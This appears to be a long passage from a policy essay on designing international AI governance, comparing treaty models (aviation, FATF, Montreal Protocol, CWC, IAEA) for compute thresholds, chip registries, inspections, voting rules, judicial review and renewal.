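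An AI treaty could let its members set the compute threshold by vote anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and require a ratified amendment to go outside that range. Parliaments would then know, when they ratified the treaty, how far the agency could extend its reach without their further approval. But the range could become outdated if training methods improve quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the lower limit after about three years and four months, perhaps before enough parliaments had approved an amendment.

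### Certifying states instead of companies

An agency that licenses training runs has to examine companies' work, and governments fear what its staff might learn. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would judge governments rather than companies.

The organisation would agree minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would then write them into its own law, for example by requiring licences for large training runs and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would certify a country after checking that it had adopted the rules and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports whose production involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

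Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country falls short of the international standards. In October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, suggested a lighter arrangement for AI, with certified independent auditors and minimum testing standards similar to those in accounting, according to The Straits Times.

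Under certification, much of the third premise no longer holds, because a regulator that the people control still makes the decisions about particular training runs. In the hard case, the national regulator would make the final decision on the company's fix. Foreign officials would monitor companies only where a government asked them to, as a small country without technical staff might.

The drawback is that a national regulator can follow every agreed procedure and still accept too much danger to foreigners. The international organisation could eventually withdraw the country's certificate, but almost certainly not within the 60 days or so before the training run ended. It could reduce the problem by requiring regulators to give full weight to harm abroad and to submit reasons for their decisions, though it would read those reasons too late to stop a particular run.

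Powerful countries may also escape the consequences of failing a standard. The Financial Action Task Force, another model for the proposal, audits governments' efforts against money laundering. In 2016 it found that American rules on company ownership failed its standard, yet it has never placed the United States on its public list of countries with weak controls. Iceland and Malta have both been on it. The United States did better on other standards, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but small countries have reason to be suspicious.

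The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for the trade limits. From 1990 its parties stopped importing the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they stopped exporting to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. However, a non-party could trade like a member if the parties found that it fully met the same limits. Every UN member had ratified by 2009. A similar exception for AI would let a government refuse the treaty on principle and keep trading with members, provided it let others confirm that it met the standards.

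A treaty backed by trade restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. Industry found affordable substitutes for CFCs, so states gave up little by joining, whereas a country that forgoes a frontier model may have nothing comparable to use. Customs officers, who can test a refrigerator for CFCs, cannot tell by inspecting a car which AI system helped to design it. Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted an American import ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles, after the United States had agreed to accept foreign programmes that were as effective as its own.

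President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested a similar use of markets in a video message to the Barbados summit, saying that access to them should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX reported. Trager and colleagues would go further and require each country to apply the trade limits to keep its own certificate. A government would then have to make a political effort to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them. But Trager and colleagues admit that if a very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

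### An agency for inspections and an agreement on chips

Belfield calls for monitoring companies and data centres as well as governments. The proposed International AI Agency would resemble the IAEA. It would develop safety standards, check compliance and help countries gain access to AI.

The agency would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test models and share the results, and governments would turn common methods into standards. Monitoring could begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Remote checks on chips would come later, and inspectors would come last. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades, since the IAEA needed more than a decade after its founding to agree on its model for inspections.

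A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to take part. Its members would register every advanced chip under a unique number, record each change of owner and check the records at random. They would stop exporting large quantities of these chips to countries that did not meet the international agency's standards, and resume once those countries complied. Malaysia would then face the same standards as every other country, which is fairer than depending on a licensing office in Washington.

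Belfield points out that the chip agreement needs the active participation of only a few states, such as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Those governments would join to protect their strong position, while most others would join because they needed chips. The design therefore does little to answer the complaint that a country has no real choice, and Belfield concedes that critics may see it as repeating the NPT's division between privileged and restricted states.

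Belfield also lists technical controls that manufacturers could later build into chips, including one that would slow or stop a chip unless an outside party kept sending signed approvals. The agency could then enforce a suspension within hours, but whoever signed the approvals could also cut off the hospitals and banks that used the same data centre. By Pettit's standard, whoever held that power would dominate the country even if they never misused it. If the host government signed the approvals instead, the country would be safe from an outside shutdown, but the agency would again depend on that government to carry out its orders.

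Milder controls intrude much less on a state's sovereignty. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, which would hamper large training runs without affecting many other uses. They could also let the agency check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if a smuggler moved a chip 1,000 kilometres farther away, the round trip would take about 10 milliseconds longer.

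The likely membership is the largest drawback for safety. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more realistic, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger over chip controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency couldn't assure Americans that Chinese developers were under restraint, so Americans would still have their best reason for refusing restraint themselves.

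### Inspection without giving away secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how inspectors can look for violations without learning everything a site contains. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. The inspection itself normally lasts up to 84 hours. The whole process therefore normally takes no more than eight and a half days, which would fit within a 100-day training run.

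Under the convention's rules on managed access, the inspected state may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their concern in another way.

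No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so governments have tried the procedure only in exercises. Inspectors rely almost entirely on routine visits, and before the pandemic they made about 240 a year to industrial sites. The United States accepts these visits under the convention, which the Senate approved in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Under American law, inspectors need a warrant if a company refuses them entry, and the president may turn them away if a visit could threaten national security. Because the United States already accepts these inspections, American officials can't easily claim that international inspection of private companies is incompatible with self-government. But the same presidential power would be a very large loophole in an AI treaty, since almost any frontier data centre has some military value.

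Random selection would work well in data centres, where Belfield suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks. Suppose a company has 290,000 chips with monitoring devices and secretly disables the devices on 29,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors examine 44 chips at random, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one disabled device, without seeing what any chip computes. This assumes that they have a complete list of chips, and they would miss another 29,000 kept in an undeclared building.

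Other rules from the chemical convention would not work for AI. A chemical factory can log off its computers to protect secrets, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers. The delay of up to 108 hours before inspectors gain access does limited harm when banned chemicals leave traces in pipes. A developer with a connection of 100 gigabits per second could copy a two-terabyte model elsewhere in under three minutes, then delete the records. An AI agency would therefore need sealed devices that record chip use continuously, and inspectors would mainly check that nobody had tampered with them. The devices could be set to report only the total amount of computing, just as the chemical test can be set to report only whether a banned substance is present.

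The agency would learn from these methods how large a training run was, but not whether the model was dangerous. National officials could run agreed safety tests while international staff watched. That would keep the model's weights under national control, but the agency would have to trust that the officials had tested the right model.

### Who can outvote whom

Even a government that trusts the inspectors will want to know who can change the rules without its consent. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice of voting rule among the questions researchers still have to answer.

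Under the Montreal Protocol's 1987 rules, the parties could tighten a limit only if two-thirds voted in favour and those states accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. This gave the most influence to the rich countries that used the most. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The parties have so far reached agreement without voting, but a state that knows it can be outvoted has less power to hold out for concessions.

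A hypothetical AI treaty has 100 parties, 4 of which host frontier developers. The hosts have 50, 25, 10 and 5 per cent of the members' compute, and the other 96 share the remaining 10 per cent equally. If every state votes, three possible rules have the following effects.

| Rule | Who can bind everyone | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all states | Any 67 states, even if all 4 hosts object | Any 34 states |
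| Two-thirds of votes weighted by compute | The two largest hosts | The largest host alone, or the second and third together |
| Two-thirds of all states, with at least 3 of the 4 hosts and 49 of the other 96 | Three hosts with 64 other states, or four hosts with 63 | Any 2 hosts, or any 34 states |

Under a simple two-thirds rule, 67 countries with no frontier developers could impose limits that fall almost entirely on the four countries that host them. Those four would need 30 allies to block the limits and would probably never join.

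Weighting votes by compute would let two governments outvote the other 98. The countries without frontier developers could not block a proposal even if the two smallest hosts joined them, because together they would hold only 25 per cent of the votes. The largest host could also outvote the second-largest with the help of the two smallest hosts and 16 other states. Every host would gain votes by building more data centres, which could encourage the race that the treaty is supposed to slow.

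The double majority prevents either group from binding the other on its own. In this example, the requirement of 49 votes from the 96 countries without frontier developers has no effect, because any proposal with 67 votes must already have at least 63 of theirs. It would matter if the treaty required only a simple majority of 51. The four hosts and 47 others could then reach the overall threshold, but the proposal would still fail because it needs 49 votes from the second group.

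A double majority can still bind a host against its will. If the United States and China were two of the four hosts, China could join the two smaller hosts and 64 other states to tighten the limits on American developers. The United States would very likely demand that all four hosts agree, which would give China a veto as well. If each host had an independent 30 per cent chance of opposing a change that safety requires, the hosts would block it 35 per cent of the time under the double majority and 76 per cent of the time under unanimity.

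A right to leave gives a host state some protection, and it weakens oversight less than stronger protections would. A party to the Montreal Protocol that loses a vote can withdraw on a year's notice, but the new limit takes effect after six months, so the party is bound by it for at least six months before it can leave. An AI treaty could also make the notice period longer than the delay before a decision takes effect, so that a host could not avoid the decision by withdrawing right after the vote.

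A vote of 100 governments suits changes to the rules, but a suspension needs a faster decision by a small board. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology. On a similar board for AI, a country that caught up could gain a seat, so the board would not permanently favour the first developers.

### Judges, parliaments and renewal

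Voting gives governments control over general rules, but a company or its country may need protection from a particular order. At a minimum, the body issuing the order should publish its reasons, as Buchanan and Keohane's criteria imply. If the evidence has to stay secret, members of the national parliament with security clearance could read the full file and state whether the public summary was fair.

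The UN's sanctions against suspected terrorists show why independent review matters. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and states froze his assets without giving him the evidence or a hearing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure freezing his assets. The next year the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review such listings. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it or refers the matter to the full Council. If an AI agency had no comparable review, courts in its member states might also refuse to apply its orders.

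An AI developer needs fast review because, in the hard case, a suspension wastes about $4 million a day. The treaty could require the board to publish its reasons within three days, and could end the suspension after 21 days unless a panel of judges upheld it. If the board was wrong, the company would lose at most about $84 million, roughly a fifth of the run's computing cost. The judges would ask whether the treaty's grounds covered the case, whether the evidence supported the board and whether the board had explained where the national regulator went wrong. They could also mistakenly lift the suspension of a dangerous model.

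Governments can disable a court by refusing to appoint judges. The United States has done so at the World Trade Organization, whose appeal body has had too few members to hear new cases since December 2019. An AI treaty should keep judges in office until their successors arrive.

Ratification lets a national parliament decide once, at the start, and periodic renewal lets later voters decide again. A treaty that lapses unless its members renew it gives them more control than one that continues unless they end it, but it also gives each host a regular chance to end the agency. If the agency needed all four hosts, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of renewing each time, the agency would have a 66 per cent chance of surviving its first renewal and a 28 per cent chance of surviving three.

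Members could reduce this danger by requiring renewal only for the powers that most limit their sovereignty. The power to refuse licences and suspend training runs might expire every five years unless national legislatures approved it again, while notification and inspection continued. If renewal failed, each government would still know whether its rivals were starting large training runs.

### A framework convention with later protocols

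A framework convention, as Singapore has suggested, would also let states accept oversight in stages. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked the General Assembly for a common international legal framework, according to Garekar. Once Singapore's convention had set up regular meetings and a secretariat, separate protocols could cover incident notification, inspection and licensing. Each protocol would need its own ratification, so a government could agree to report accidents without giving anyone the power to refuse a licence.

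A framework convention followed by separate protocols respects consent more fully than any other design here, but it can be very slow. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the 1985 ozone convention. The climate convention was adopted in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, entered into force only in 2005 and without the United States. Frontier AI has few producers, as the ozone problem did, but the amount of money at stake is closer to that in climate change. Governments could also ratify the convention and never accept a protocol that imposed any restraints.

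### Designing institutions before the major powers want them

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that detailed designs of this kind are largely wasted effort. Governments create strong institutions when their interests align, and clever drafting can't align them. The naval arms race continued for years after the First World War and stopped with the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. On AI, he argues, the United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries, while inspection would expose secrets that both leading powers guard closely.

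He also thinks diplomacy is too slow. Negotiators might begin with deepfakes and jobs, but their governments might then decide halfway through that AI is mainly a security matter and discard the compromises already reached. He says this nearly happened to the European Union's AI Act. *International AI Institutions* adds that states increasingly adapt existing bodies instead of creating new ones, and that American policy has shifted towards agreements that are not legally binding.

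Events since July 2026 support part of Leicht's view. The United States and China reached their narrow deal on AI incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, and neither had backed earlier central safety initiatives, according to Berliner Zeitung. But his claim that governments do not share an understanding of AI is now weaker. António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in an AI debate, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global". Greater awareness in other countries does not give the United States a new reason to accept a licence.

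Early design can make a later agreement quicker. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, states were able to adopt a convention on notification of nuclear accidents, partly because the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on the subject in 1985. States adopted the ozone framework convention two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The convention did not limit any chemicals, but it gave negotiators a forum and procedures to use when the evidence arrived. Neither case shows that good design can persuade an unwilling great power. In the ozone case, the United States had already restricted CFCs at home and wanted other countries to do the same.

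Leicht himself wants proposals ready "in the drawer" for crisis summits, provided leaders can adopt one part without the rest. Several of the designs here would allow this. A common incident-reporting form, a method for checking chips at random or a compute threshold could each work alone, but a court and a double majority make sense only with an agency to control.

A crisis agreement could undermine self-government if leaders bind their countries overnight. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning against letting political anger crowd out expert advice. The law of treaties lets states apply an agreement provisionally before they ratify it. Negotiators could use this to start emergency inspections at once and have them end after twelve months unless national parliaments approved. Rival states would get early assurance about each other, and legislatures could still say no after studying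 the inspectors' findings.
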